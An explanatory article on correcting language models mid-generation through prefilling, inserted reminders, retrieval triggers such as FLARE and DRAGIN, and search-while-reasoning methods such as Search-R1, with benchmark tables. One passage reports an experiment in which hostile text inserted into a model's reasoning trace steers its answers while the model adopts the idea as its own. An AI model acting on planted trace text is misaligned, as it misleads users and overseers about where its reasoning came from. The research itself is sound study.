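# Correcting language models partway through their output with inserted evidence, reminders and feedback

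## What does it mean to correct a model partway through its output?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes each token from all the text before it, so a mistake near the start of an answer can affect everything after it. Some methods try to repair such mistakes before the answer is finished. A program stops the model partway through its output, adds text to its context, such as a retrieved document, an objection, a reminder or an update, and lets it continue. The general name for this is mid-generation insertion.

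### One token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), describes how a language model generates text one token at a time. The model takes in a prefix and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the book's example, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A sampling procedure picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, and appends it to the prefix. The model then computes a new distribution from the longer prefix. The procedure thus draws each token $w_i$ from $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, where $w_{<i}$ is everything earlier in the sequence: the prompt, the model's own output so far and any inserted text.

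One of the textbook's examples is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a very likely first token, and once it is in the prefix, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next one. Errors build up in the same way. Suppose the user also asks how old the author was when the book came out. The right answer is 50, since Darwin was born in February 1809 and the book appeared in November 1859. For the publication year, the model might assign most of the probability to 1859 and a little to 1869, but happen to sample 1869. The natural continuation is then to subtract 1809 correctly and write 60, which is the wrong age.

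The model receives even a turn-by-turn chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, the company behind a popular software library for running language models, explains the conversion in its guide *Chat templates*. Every message has a role: "system" for standing directions, "user" for what the person writes and "assistant" for what the model writes. A chat template joins the messages into one string and marks the roles with control tokens. Formats differ even between models built on the same base, and using the wrong control tokens makes performance drastically worse. The string normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue writing the user's message.

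The model gets no separate proof of who wrote each part of the text it receives. Whoever controls that text can write half a sentence under the assistant's label, leave off the token that would end the message, and have the model continue from there. Developers call this prefilling.

Reasoning models add another region to the string, the reasoning trace, where they write out their working before the final answer. The trace sits between opening and closing markers. For the Darwin question, it might contain both dates and the subtraction, while the answer is just "60". Hugging Face's library lets a developer prefill the trace too, but only by specifying it as the part to prefill. Prefilling the answer closes the trace first, so the model can no longer continue inside it.

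This loop never removes a token. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, call this a limitation of text generation "almost by definition". A model that has written 1869 can add "no, 1859", but 1869 stays in the prefix and can influence every later token. To remove 1869, a controller (a program wrapped around the model) has to edit the sequence.

Researchers have built partial exceptions. *SequenceMatch* (2023) gives the model a backspace action because deleting recent tokens saves computation compared with editing earlier ones. A model stores intermediate results for each token it has processed, and those results depend only on that token and the ones before it. Deleting the last few tokens therefore leaves the remaining results valid, whereas changing a token in the middle means recomputing everything after it. Zhang and colleagues trained models to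 emit a reset token once an answer has turned unsafe and then start again. With Llama-3-8B, unsafe responses fell from 5.3% to 1.5%. The software removes everything before the reset token from the answer the user sees, but the abandoned text stays in the prefix while the model writes the replacement. Only deleting the text from the prefix, known as rollback, stops it from influencing what comes next.

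### Stopping and continuing

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, give a compact notation for the procedure. Let $M$ be the model and $q$ the query. Left alone, the model produces a reasoning trace $r$ of $T$ tokens and an answer $a$, or $M(q) \mapsto (r, a)$. An interruption splits the run into two stages:

$$M(q) \mapsto r_{:X}$$

$$M(q,\; r_{:X},\; i) \mapsto (r'_{X:},\; a')$$

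Here $X$ is the fraction of the trace at which generation stops, $r_{:X}$ is the trace up to that point and $i$ is the insertion. The model then writes the rest of the trace, $r'_{X:}$, and a new answer, $a'$. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same in both stages, and only the prefix changes. In the running example, $q$ asks for Darwin's age, $r_{:X}$ ends with "published in 1869", $i$ might be a sentence from an encyclopedia, and $a'$ ought to be 50. If there are several interruptions, the second stage repeats.

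This setup gives two quantities to measure. $A_i(X)$ is the probability that $a'$ is correct given the cut point and the insertion, and $L_i(X)$ is the number of tokens the model writes after the cut. To measure them, Wu and colleagues let the model finish a trace, then cut it at set fractions between 10% and 90% of its length. A live system cannot place its cuts that way because $T$ is unknown until the model stops.

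In the updates that Wu and colleagues study, the insertion changes the task, for example by altering a value in a maths problem, and so changes the correct answer. The model had made no mistake before the update. In the Darwin case, the question stays the same and the trace is wrong. Both cases require the model to change course, but they are different tests, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

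### Four choices

Anyone designing a method of this kind has to decide when to interrupt the model, what to insert, where to insert it, whose voice to write it in, and what to do with the text already written.

The trigger is the rule for when to interrupt the model. Many triggers have nothing to do with errors. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a spoken assistant whose controller interrupts the model when a new fragment of the user's speech arrives, when a tool returns a result, when the audio is about to run out, or when the user breaks in. Interrupting because of the wrong date requires some way to detect it, which could be a verifier (a program or model that judges whether a piece of output is correct), a search that turns up a contradicting document, or the model's own stated doubt. Stated doubt looks unpromising. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail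 to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026), four models stated their confidence after every step of a maths problem. At the first faulty step, each model's stated confidence still averaged at least 95%, so a controller waiting for a dip would almost never interrupt.

The inserted content can be as little as a number. Theron overwrote the stated confidence at the first faulty step with 10% and left the faulty reasoning in place. Compared with a stated confidence of 95%, this raised the share of attempts that reached a correct answer by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Each model was tested on problems it solved on some attempts and failed on others, so it was already capable of solving them. The same change to steps that were already correct lowered the solve rate by as much as 22.8 points. Theron found the first faulty step in each attempt using a much stronger model,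 Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the reference solution, something a deployed system would rarely have.

In the Darwin answer, a low-confidence tag after 1869 shows that something may be wrong, but not what. "Check the year" points to the part to check, and an encyclopedia sentence with the year 1859 supplies the correction. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey of correction methods, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) describe a trade-off in which a single score is easy to build into the generation process, while feedback in natural language can pinpoint the fault or suggest a remedy.

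Corrections also differ in where they are placed and whose voice they use. Wu and colleagues mostly insert theirs into the open reasoning trace, written in the first person as if by the model. They write that an update has arrived from the user, give the update between tags, and add that the model has verified its source and needs to revise its reasoning. Alternatively, they close the trace, add the update as a user message and open a new assistant turn. This works badly with some models. Qwen3, for example, supports only one block of reasoning and often loses the expected format afterwards.

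A model can treat text inserted into its reasoning trace as its own. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists with one near-certain member, such as Einstein among the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a line into the trace against naming that member. When the line included a hostile reason ("I hate human"), the share of lists with the expected name fell from 99.7% to 26.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 99.8% to 8.1% for Qwen3-235B. A user's request to leave Einstein out would presumably work as well, so a smaller comparison of where the line was placed is more informative. When the line was in the user's prompt, the model attributed it to the user in its reasoning, but when it was in the trace, the model continued as if the idea were its own, with phrases like "I should avoid Lincoln". This comparison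 is a case study, though Hao and colleagues report the same pattern in every model family they tried. A correction to Darwin's date could likewise be inserted as a user's complaint, a document from a search tool, or a second thought in the model's own trace.

Last, the controller can keep the earlier text, cut it or replace it.

| Earlier text | What the model continues from | What the controller needs |
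|---|---|---|
| Kept | "Darwin published it in 1869. An encyclopedia gives 1859." | Only the evidence; both years stay in the prefix |
| Cut | "An encyclopedia gives 1859. Darwin published it in" | The point where the error begins |
| Replaced | "Darwin published it in 1859." | The right answer |

Keeping the text already written saves work. As *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) describes, most reasoning models cannot easily take in new information while thinking, so they either stop and lose the unfinished reasoning or continue without the information. Discarding all the text is wasteful when the error comes late. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) notes that a full reset may discard a long passage to fix a small segment, and compares this with a method that flags the faulty segment and rewrites only that. The controller in *Never Stop Thinking* combines keeping and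 cutting. It keeps the partial reasoning, but when a user interrupts, it cuts the assistant's reply at the last word the user heard, so the prefix matches the conversation as the user experienced it.

### Neither a better prompt nor a second draft

Pan and colleagues sort correction methods by whether they act during training, during generation, or after the output is complete. Mid-generation insertion is one way to correct a model during generation. Other methods in this group generate several candidates and pick the best, or use a score to choose the next step, and these need not add any text to the prefix.

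A better prompt helps with errors that someone foresaw. A developer could paste the encyclopedia entry above the question before the model starts, but would have to guess that the model would get the date wrong. An insertion can address the date the model actually wrote, 1869. The usual fallback, as Wu and colleagues describe it, is to abort the run, edit the context by hand and start again, which discards the partial work.

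In revision, the model finishes its answer, including the "60", and then writes a new version in response to its own or someone else's criticism. Pan and colleagues count it as an advantage that this needs no access to the model's parameters. The disadvantage is that the model must first write a full draft, and the whole mistaken argument is usually still in the prefix when it starts rewriting. The distinction between revision and insertion is less clear for agents, which are models that work through a long task by calling tools. A search result that arrives between two of an agent's messages comes after a finished message but partway through the task, so it is an insertion relative to the task.

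### What the model learned and what it is given

Whether an insertion works depends partly on what it conflicts with. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, distinguishes two sources of knowledge. Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training, stored in its weights, and can state without being given a source. Contextual knowledge is information supplied in the prefix, such as a retrieved document. A contradiction between the two is a context-memory conflict. Augenstein also describes conflict within the weights, where contradictory versions of a fact in the training data left the model's knowledge of it unstable. Such a conflict is one possible reason 1869 got its small share of the probability.

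In the Darwin example, the encyclopedia and the training data most likely agree, and both contradict the slip. Correction is harder when a document gives a recent figure that contradicts an older one the model learned in training. In the worst case, the document is wrong and the model had the fact right. The slip itself doesn't fit well as either supplied evidence or learned knowledge, because nobody supplied it and the model may well have learned otherwise. Once it is in the prefix, though, it can affect later tokens much as a document would. An insertion may therefore have to overcome both what the model learned and what it has just written.

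### Who is able to insert text

All of this requires control over the token sequence. An experimenter has that control with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The company behind a closed model decides how much control outsiders get, and Anthropic has narrowed it for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject any request that ends in a partly written assistant message. The guide advises developers who used prefilling for reminders to put the reminders in the user's turn.

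The reasoning trace is even harder to reach. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a developer who changes the messages, tools or system prompt that preceded a block of reasoning must opt to drop that block, or the request fails. Anthropic says it does this to stop others from extracting the reasoning to train their own models.

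Developers can still add text between steps of a conversation, though not in the middle of a line of reasoning. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* lists several recent models that accept a new system message partway through a conversation, after a user turn. For long agent tasks on Claude Fable 5.1, the prompting guide recommends sending one particular reminder this way after each round of tool results.

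Most published experiments therefore use open-weight models, often small ones. Hao and colleagues say they left out closed models because those models' reasoning is not public. Theron's four models have 7 to 15 billion parameters, and the main experiments by Wu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. None of these is close to the strongest closed models in ability. Only the developer can run the same test on a closed model that hides its trace and does not allow prefilling.

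## When should a system stop to retrieve evidence, and what should it search for?

Most systems that give a model retrieved documents search only once, before the model starts writing. This setup, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), uses the user's question as the search query and puts the results in the prompt. One search is often enough for a short factual question, but a question with several steps may not contain the words the search needs. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) gives the example "Why did the founder of Versus die?" The useful page is about Gianni Versace, whose name doesn't appear until the model has worked out who founded Versus. Active retrieval means deciding during generation when to search and what to search for.

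### Searching on a schedule

Earlier methods searched at fixed intervals. According to Jiang and colleagues, kNN-LM (2020) searches at every token, and RETRO (2022) and IC-RALM (2023) search every 4 to 32 tokens. IRCoT (2022) searches after each sentence of the model's reasoning, using that sentence as the query, and adds the results to the prefix before the model writes the next sentence.

A system that retrieves on a schedule searches whether or not the model needs help. Its query is also based on what the model has just written, but the next sentence may be about something else. Suppose the question is whether Kurram Garhi and Trojkrsti are in the same country, and the model has just written that Kurram Garhi is in Pakistan. A search with that sentence is unlikely to find anything about Trojkrsti.

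### FLARE: drafting the next sentence first

Jiang and colleagues' own method, FLARE, gets its query from the sentence the model is about to write. It works as follows:

1. The controller searches with the user's question, and the model writes its first sentence with the results in the prefix.
2. For each later sentence, the model first writes a draft without any retrieved documents.
3. The controller looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of the draft. If none falls below a threshold $\theta$, the draft joins the answer.
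4. Otherwise, the controller turns the draft into a query and searches.
5. It puts the new documents in front of the user's question, drops any from earlier searches, and has the model write the sentence again.

In symbols, with $x$ for the question, $y_{<t}$ for the answer so far, $\hat{s}_t$ for the draft and $D_{q_t}$ for the documents that query $q_t$ returns, the next sentence is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_t & \text{if every token of } \hat{s}_t \text{ has probability} \ge \theta \\ \mathrm{LM}([D_{q_t}, x, y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

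The system searches if even one token in a sentence has a probability below $\theta$. It therefore never searches after the first sentence when $\theta = 0$, and searches for every sentence when $\theta = 1$. In the Darwin example, 1869 was an improbable token, so almost any useful threshold would flag it.

The draft can make a bad query because it may contain the error. In the paper's example, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", but Biden attended the University of Delaware. Searching for that sentence may return pages about Pennsylvania. One remedy is to mask every token with a probability below a second threshold, $\beta$, which leaves roughly "Joe Biden attended" as the query. The other is to have a model write a question that the doubtful phrase would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If the search returns a passage that mentions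 Delaware, the model has the right name in its prefix when it rewrites the sentence. The two remedies did about equally well in a direct comparison.

FLARE discards the doubtful sentence before it joins the answer, so "University of Pennsylvania" is no longer in the prefix when the model writes the replacement. This is easier than correcting an error that stays in the prefix, because the model has nothing to retract. But FLARE never revisits a sentence it has accepted. If the model is confident of a wrong university, the error stays in the prefix for the rest of the answer.

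### What FLARE gained

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, on at most 500 examples from each of four datasets. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. StrategyQA has yes/no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?" ASQA has ambiguous questions that need long answers, and WikiAsp asks for summaries. Scores are the percentage of answers that match the reference (exact match), except on WikiAsp, where they measure factual consistency.

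| When the system searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| Once, before writing | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 52.4 |
| Every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| After every sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 53.4 |

The "after every sentence" row follows IRCoT's schedule but does not copy IRCoT exactly. FLARE's lead is large on 2WikiMultihopQA and small on ASQA and WikiAsp. On StrategyQA, compared with no search, a single search made the model worse, while FLARE improved its score by 4.4 points. That dataset had only 229 questions, so the gain is about ten questions.

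Much of the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA came from changing the search query. When the system searched for every sentence, using the previous sentence as the query scored 39.0, and using a draft of the next sentence scored 48.8. Masking low-confidence words in the draft and searching only when confidence was low raised the score to 51.0. Jiang and colleagues also tried prompting the model to write its own search commands, which later models were trained to do, but this scored only 42.4.

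Raising the threshold $\theta$ made FLARE search more often, but this didn't always improve its answers. Jiang and colleagues found that the 2WikiMultihopQA score levelled off once FLARE was searching for more than 60% of sentences. The StrategyQA score fell once the share passed 50%, which they attributed to noise from unnecessary documents. They chose $\theta$ for each dataset using separate development questions, with 0.4 for StrategyQA and 0.8 for the others. Anyone applying FLARE to a new task would probably need example questions with known answers to choose a threshold.

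FLARE gave no significant gain on two further datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5. Wizard of Wikipedia is a set of conversations whose replies average about 20 tokens, so there is little need for several searches. On ELI5, which asks for in-depth explanations, a single search did not help significantly either. FLARE also takes more computation, because the model runs again after every search. The new documents go at the front of the prefix, so a simple implementation has to reprocess the whole answer so far.

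### Other ways to decide: DRAGIN and Self-RAG

DRAGIN (2024) keeps the idea of watching for uncertainty but measures it differently. Su, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, explain that it combines attention with entropy. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

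$$H_t = -\sum_{w} P(w \mid w_{<t}) \log P(w \mid w_{<t})$$

DRAGIN decides when to retrieve partly by measuring the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. It ignores common words such as "the", where uncertainty is a poor sign that the model lacks a fact. To build the query, it uses attention to choose words from anywhere in the context, so the search can include a name from several sentences back.

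Self-RAG (2023) instead trains the model to write special "reflection tokens", some of which signal the controller to search. This requires fine-tuning, so it does not work with an off-the-shelf model. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, point out that Self-RAG's training examples teach the model to search when a request needs facts, rather than when the model lacks them. For example, a question about the capital of the United States needs a fact, but almost any model can answer it without searching.

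Cheng and colleagues also measured how often each method correctly decides whether to search. Half of their test requests called for a search, so guessing would score 50%. With 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, FLARE was right 56.5% of the time and Self-RAG 60.1%. On the part of the test where the decision depended on whether the model already had the answer, their scores were 53.6% and 56.0%. Cheng and colleagues' own classifiers, which use the model's internal state after the question, scored 85.3% overall and 72.3% on that part, but they had the advantage of being trained on examples built much like the test. The test also scores a single decision per request, whereas FLARE decides sentence by sentence in a long answer.

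### Do the elaborate triggers beat simple ones?

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 35 methods on Llama 3.1 8B in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, using 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight were published retrieval systems, including IRCoT, FLARE and DRAGIN. The other 27 used general measures of uncertainty, such as the mean entropy of the tokens in an answer. In these 27, the model first answers without retrieval, and a small classifier uses the uncertainty score to decide whether to search. If a search is run, the model answers again with the results. These methods never interrupt the model, so the comparison also shows where interrupting it helps.

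| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy (%) | 2WikiMultihopQA: accuracy (%) | 2WikiMultihopQA: model calls | 2WikiMultihopQA: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 31.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6 | 37.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean entropy | 49.8 | 37.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| IRCoT | 47.8 | 45.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 42.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 45.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

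Accuracy is the share of outputs that contain the right answer, and calls and searches are averages per question. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries that usually need only one fact, interrupting the model did not improve on a single search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the methods that search during generation did clearly better. The best of the 27 uncertainty measures reached 38.4% on that dataset, compared with 45.6% for DRAGIN.

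IRCoT did as well as DRAGIN on 2WikiMultihopQA without testing whether the model was uncertain. The advantage therefore seems to come more from searching again as the reasoning produces new names than from choosing the right moment to search. With its trigger, DRAGIN ran about a third fewer searches than IRCoT but made more calls to the model, and a model call can use more resources than a search.

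Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested how well each method's trigger score separates questions the model can answer unaided from those it cannot. They used AUC, the probability that a question the model gets wrong receives a higher uncertainty score than one it gets right, so guessing gives 0.5. Across the six datasets, AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.58 for DRAGIN and from 0.51 to 0.62 for FLARE. Mean entropy did better, at 0.62 to 0.74, but still made many mistakes.

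A system can also decide before the model writes anything whether to search. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested 27 features that mostly describe the question, such as the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and places it mentions, or whether it asks for a comparison. Triggers based on these features need no extra model calls and often scored close to those based on uncertainty. Some, though, made the same decision for nearly every question. On Natural Questions, the trigger based on page views searched 92% of the time and scored 49.8%, about the same as always searching. On TriviaQA, one based on how often names appear in a large text collection searched 4% of the time and scored 63.2%, about the same as never searching. A trigger that uses only the question also cannot react to an error the model makes while writing, such as 1869.

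For comparison, Marina and colleagues include an ideal trigger that searches only when the model's unaided answer is wrong. It would score 60.8% on Natural Questions, against 49.6% for always searching. The difference means that on about 11% of the questions, the model would have been right on its own but was wrong after reading the search results. No real trigger could match the ideal one, which depends on having the right answer in advance, but better decisions about when to search could prevent some of these errors.

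### Starting the search early

The methods so far stop the model while they search. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put the delay at 100 to 500 milliseconds per search of an outside source, and these delays add up. Their system tries to predict the model's uncertainty several tokens ahead so it can search while the model keeps writing.

A small network uses the model's internal state to estimate whether entropy will cross a threshold within the next ten tokens. If so, the system may wait up to five tokens for an unfinished phrase to become clearer. For example, waiting can turn a poor query like "The main cause of the" into a good one like "The main cause of the 2008 financial crisis". A second small model then writes the query. If the results arrive late or the prediction fails, the system falls back to stopping and waiting.

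With Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the average time per answer from 9.2 to 5.2 seconds compared with a system that stops for each search. On HotpotQA, another dataset of questions that combine several articles, exact match slipped only from 69.2% to 68.7%. FLARE took 6.8 seconds, so the saving over FLARE was about a quarter. (The accuracy figures are not comparable with those of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who got 41.0% on HotpotQA from the same size of Llama model with one search, using a different search method and scoring rule.)

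The forecasts had an AUC of 0.81, against 0.66 for a forecast from current entropy alone, but 48% of questions still needed at least one stop. Most of the small loss in accuracy came from questions whose second search depends on the result of the first, because the system writes the second query before it has the name it needs. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which closed models don't provide. Because the network learns to predict high entropy, it will probably miss errors the model makes when entropy is low.

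### Errors the model makes with confidence

Jiang and colleagues based FLARE on evidence that when a model assigns low probability to its own words, it often lacks the relevant knowledge. Later work supports this to a degree. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), answers written without retrieval became steadily less accurate as the cutoff let in more uncertain ones. *L-RAG* (Voloshyn, 2026) used the average entropy of an answer's first tokens to decide when to search. In tests on Phi-2, a small and old model, it skipped 8% of searches and was still as accurate as always searching. When it skipped 26%, accuracy fell by about two points.

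But a model can assign high probability to a false statement. If it has learned a single dominant but wrong answer, every token of that answer can clear the threshold. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model named the wrong film director, Mario Camerini. DRAGIN's uncertainty score was low for the name and high for "II", which the model had copied from the question. Searching at "II" would interrupt the model in the wrong place and leave the false name unchecked.

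In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are. They found trivia questions that a model reliably answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the wording around each question in ways a real user might and collected the cases where the model answered wrongly. They set the certainty cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers were above the cutoff, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter one showed similar levels of certainty when wrong.

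These percentages cover only errors on questions that the model could otherwise answer, so they do not measure what share of all errors a trigger would miss. Still, the problem is common even with a cutoff chosen to keep it small. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. About 20% of the wrong answers from the original Mistral model began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9, which is above the 0.8 cutoff that FLARE used on most datasets. A later token in the same answer could still trigger a search.

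The uncertainty signal can also reverse once a document is in the prefix. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) reports two combinations of model and dataset in which, with a single retrieved passage, answers the passage did not support tended to look more certain than answers it did support. The AUCs were 0.285 and 0.200, well below chance. Adding a second passage restored the signal. The samples were small, and in the more extreme case only 7 of 100 answers had support. If the reversal is real, a system that has just inserted one incomplete document could be especially bad at detecting that it needs another.

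### Checking claims against the training data

QuCo-RAG, a system by Min and colleagues, decides when to retrieve by searching an index of about 4 trillion tokens of training text, rather than by using the model's own confidence. Before the model starts writing, QuCo-RAG checks how often the names in the question appear in that text, and retrieves documents if they are rare. After each sentence, a small model extracts claims that link two names by a relation, such as a film "directed by" a person. If the two names never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training text, the system searches for the first of the two names together with the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

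With OLMo-2 models, whose training data is public, QuCo-RAG beat every other method on both 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. The 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score on 2WikiMultihopQA was 32.7, against 23.7 with a single search. Without the check after each sentence, the score fell to 27.6, so checking during generation accounts for much of the gain. The same index helped models with undisclosed training data. GPT-5-chat's score rose from 51.0 with a single search to 59.7 with QuCo-RAG. FLARE could not run on GPT-5-chat because of limits in the model's API.

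In the same tests, FLARE and DRAGIN scored below a single search with all three sizes of OLMo-2 on both datasets. This is hard to reconcile with FLARE's lead of almost 12 points in the original paper. The models differ, and thresholds chosen for text-davinci-003 may not suit OLMo-2. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results, FLARE scored above a single search on 2WikiMultihopQA but below it on HotpotQA. FLARE's original results therefore do not seem to carry over reliably to other models.

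Min and colleagues' test on long ASQA answers adds to the evidence that frequent searching can do harm, but the result depends on the measure. Searching after every sentence took 11 searches per question and lowered ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, from 21.9 without search to 20.3, and FLARE lowered it to 19.1. But both methods beat no search on a combined score that includes a model's judgment of correctness. DRAGIN did worse than no search on both measures.

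Counting names can also give wrong results. Two names can appear together without having the relation stated in the model's output, and a true claim can look unsupported if the text uses a nickname. An index built in 2024 doesn't cover the events of 2025. The method checks pairs of names, not numbers. Even if it treated a year as a name, it would probably accept 1869 as the date of Darwin's book, because "Darwin" and "1869" almost certainly appear near each other somewhere in 4 trillion tokens.

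## Do models that search while reasoning use what they find to correct themselves?

A model can also start a search itself, without an outside trigger like FLARE's. It writes a query as part of its reasoning, and a controller pauses it, runs the search and inserts the results into the reasoning before the model continues. Whether the model searches and how it uses the results therefore depend on the same reasoning that may already contain a mistake.

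### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this pattern as a prompting method. The prompt contained a few worked examples that alternated thoughts, actions and observations. The model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. After each search or lookup, the controller appended the result as an observation, and the model wrote its next thought.

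With PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, ReAct scored 27.4% on HotpotQA, slightly below the 29.4% for step-by-step reasoning without search. It did better on FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, with 60.9% against 56.3%. Yao and colleagues also labelled 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without search and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% without search. The model often looped, repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, from which the model had trouble recovering.

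*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct's gains in planning tasks, such as the household game AlfWorld, come from worked examples that closely resemble the test problem rather than from mixing reasoning and action. The critique doesn't cover the results on question answering.

### Search-o1: condensing documents first

*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied the pattern to the long reasoning traces of QwQ-32B-Preview. The model writes a query between two markers whenever it lacks knowledge. At the closing marker, the controller pauses the model and retrieves ten web results. Whole pages are long and can disrupt the reasoning, so the same model, in a separate run, reads the pages, the query and the trace so far and writes a short extract, which is the only text added to the trace.

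| How QwQ-32B-Preview searched | GPQA science questions (%) | Four multi-step datasets (%) | Coding problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 58.1 | 26.8 | 33.0 |
| Once, before reasoning | 58.6 | 33.9 | 24.1 |
| By its own queries | 61.6 | 41.8 | 26.8 |
| By its own queries, with extracts (Search-o1) | 63.6 | 44.0 | 33.0 |

The second column is the average exact match on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and two similar datasets. Most of the gain there came from letting the model write its own queries, and the extracts added about two points. The extracts also added two points on GPQA, but that is only four questions, because the test used the 198-question "diamond" subset. On coding problems, searching lowered scores unless the model condensed the results, and even then it didn't raise them.

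Condensing could also make correction less likely. The model sees its earlier reasoning when it writes the extract, and it is told to pick out what advances that reasoning. If the reasoning dates Darwin's book to 1869, the extract might leave out a sentence that gives 1859. Final-answer scores don't show how often this happens.

### Search-R1: learning to search

Search-o1 relies on instructions, whereas *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to search by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it wrote in successful attempts. The model reasons, writes a query between search tags, receives three Wikipedia passages and continues until it answers or reaches its limit on actions. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the controller inserts a correction in the first person: "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The reward is 1 if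 the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

A finished attempt mixes tokens from the model with tokens from the search engine, and Jin and colleagues train only on the former. In the main version of the method, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\, I(y_t)=1} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right]$$

Here $I(y_t)$ is 1 if the model wrote token $y_t$ and 0 if the token came from a retrieved passage. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the attempt went than expected. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and clipping limits how much one update can change that probability.

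Without the mask $I$, a correct answer would also train the model to reproduce the wording of the passages it retrieved, and a wrong answer would train it away from that wording even if the passages were accurate. The model didn't write those words, so rewarding or penalising them teaches it nothing about searching. The mask affects only the training signal, and the passages stay in the prefix, where the model can use them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 43.1% over seven question-answering datasets with the mask and 34.3% without it. *R-Search* (2025) masks documents for the same reason but still trains on the evidence the model writes from them in its own words.

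Jin and colleagues report a 41% relative gain over a single search for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 30.4% to 43.1%. They report a 20% gain for a 3-billion-parameter model. The 41% gain comes from the best of four combinations of starting model and training algorithm, and the other three gained between 15% and 30%.

### Refining after each search

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, added a step to this loop. Their system, AutoRefine, has the model write a short summary of the useful evidence after each search, before it reasons further. The documents stay in the trace. AutoRefine also changes the reward, so that an attempt with a wrong final answer still earns 0.1 if its summaries contain the right answer.

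The averages below cover the same seven datasets, with the best variant of each trained method.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters (%) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| One search before writing | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Search-o1's prompting method | 25.5 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 33.6 | 43.1 |
| AutoRefine | 40.5 | 45.5 |

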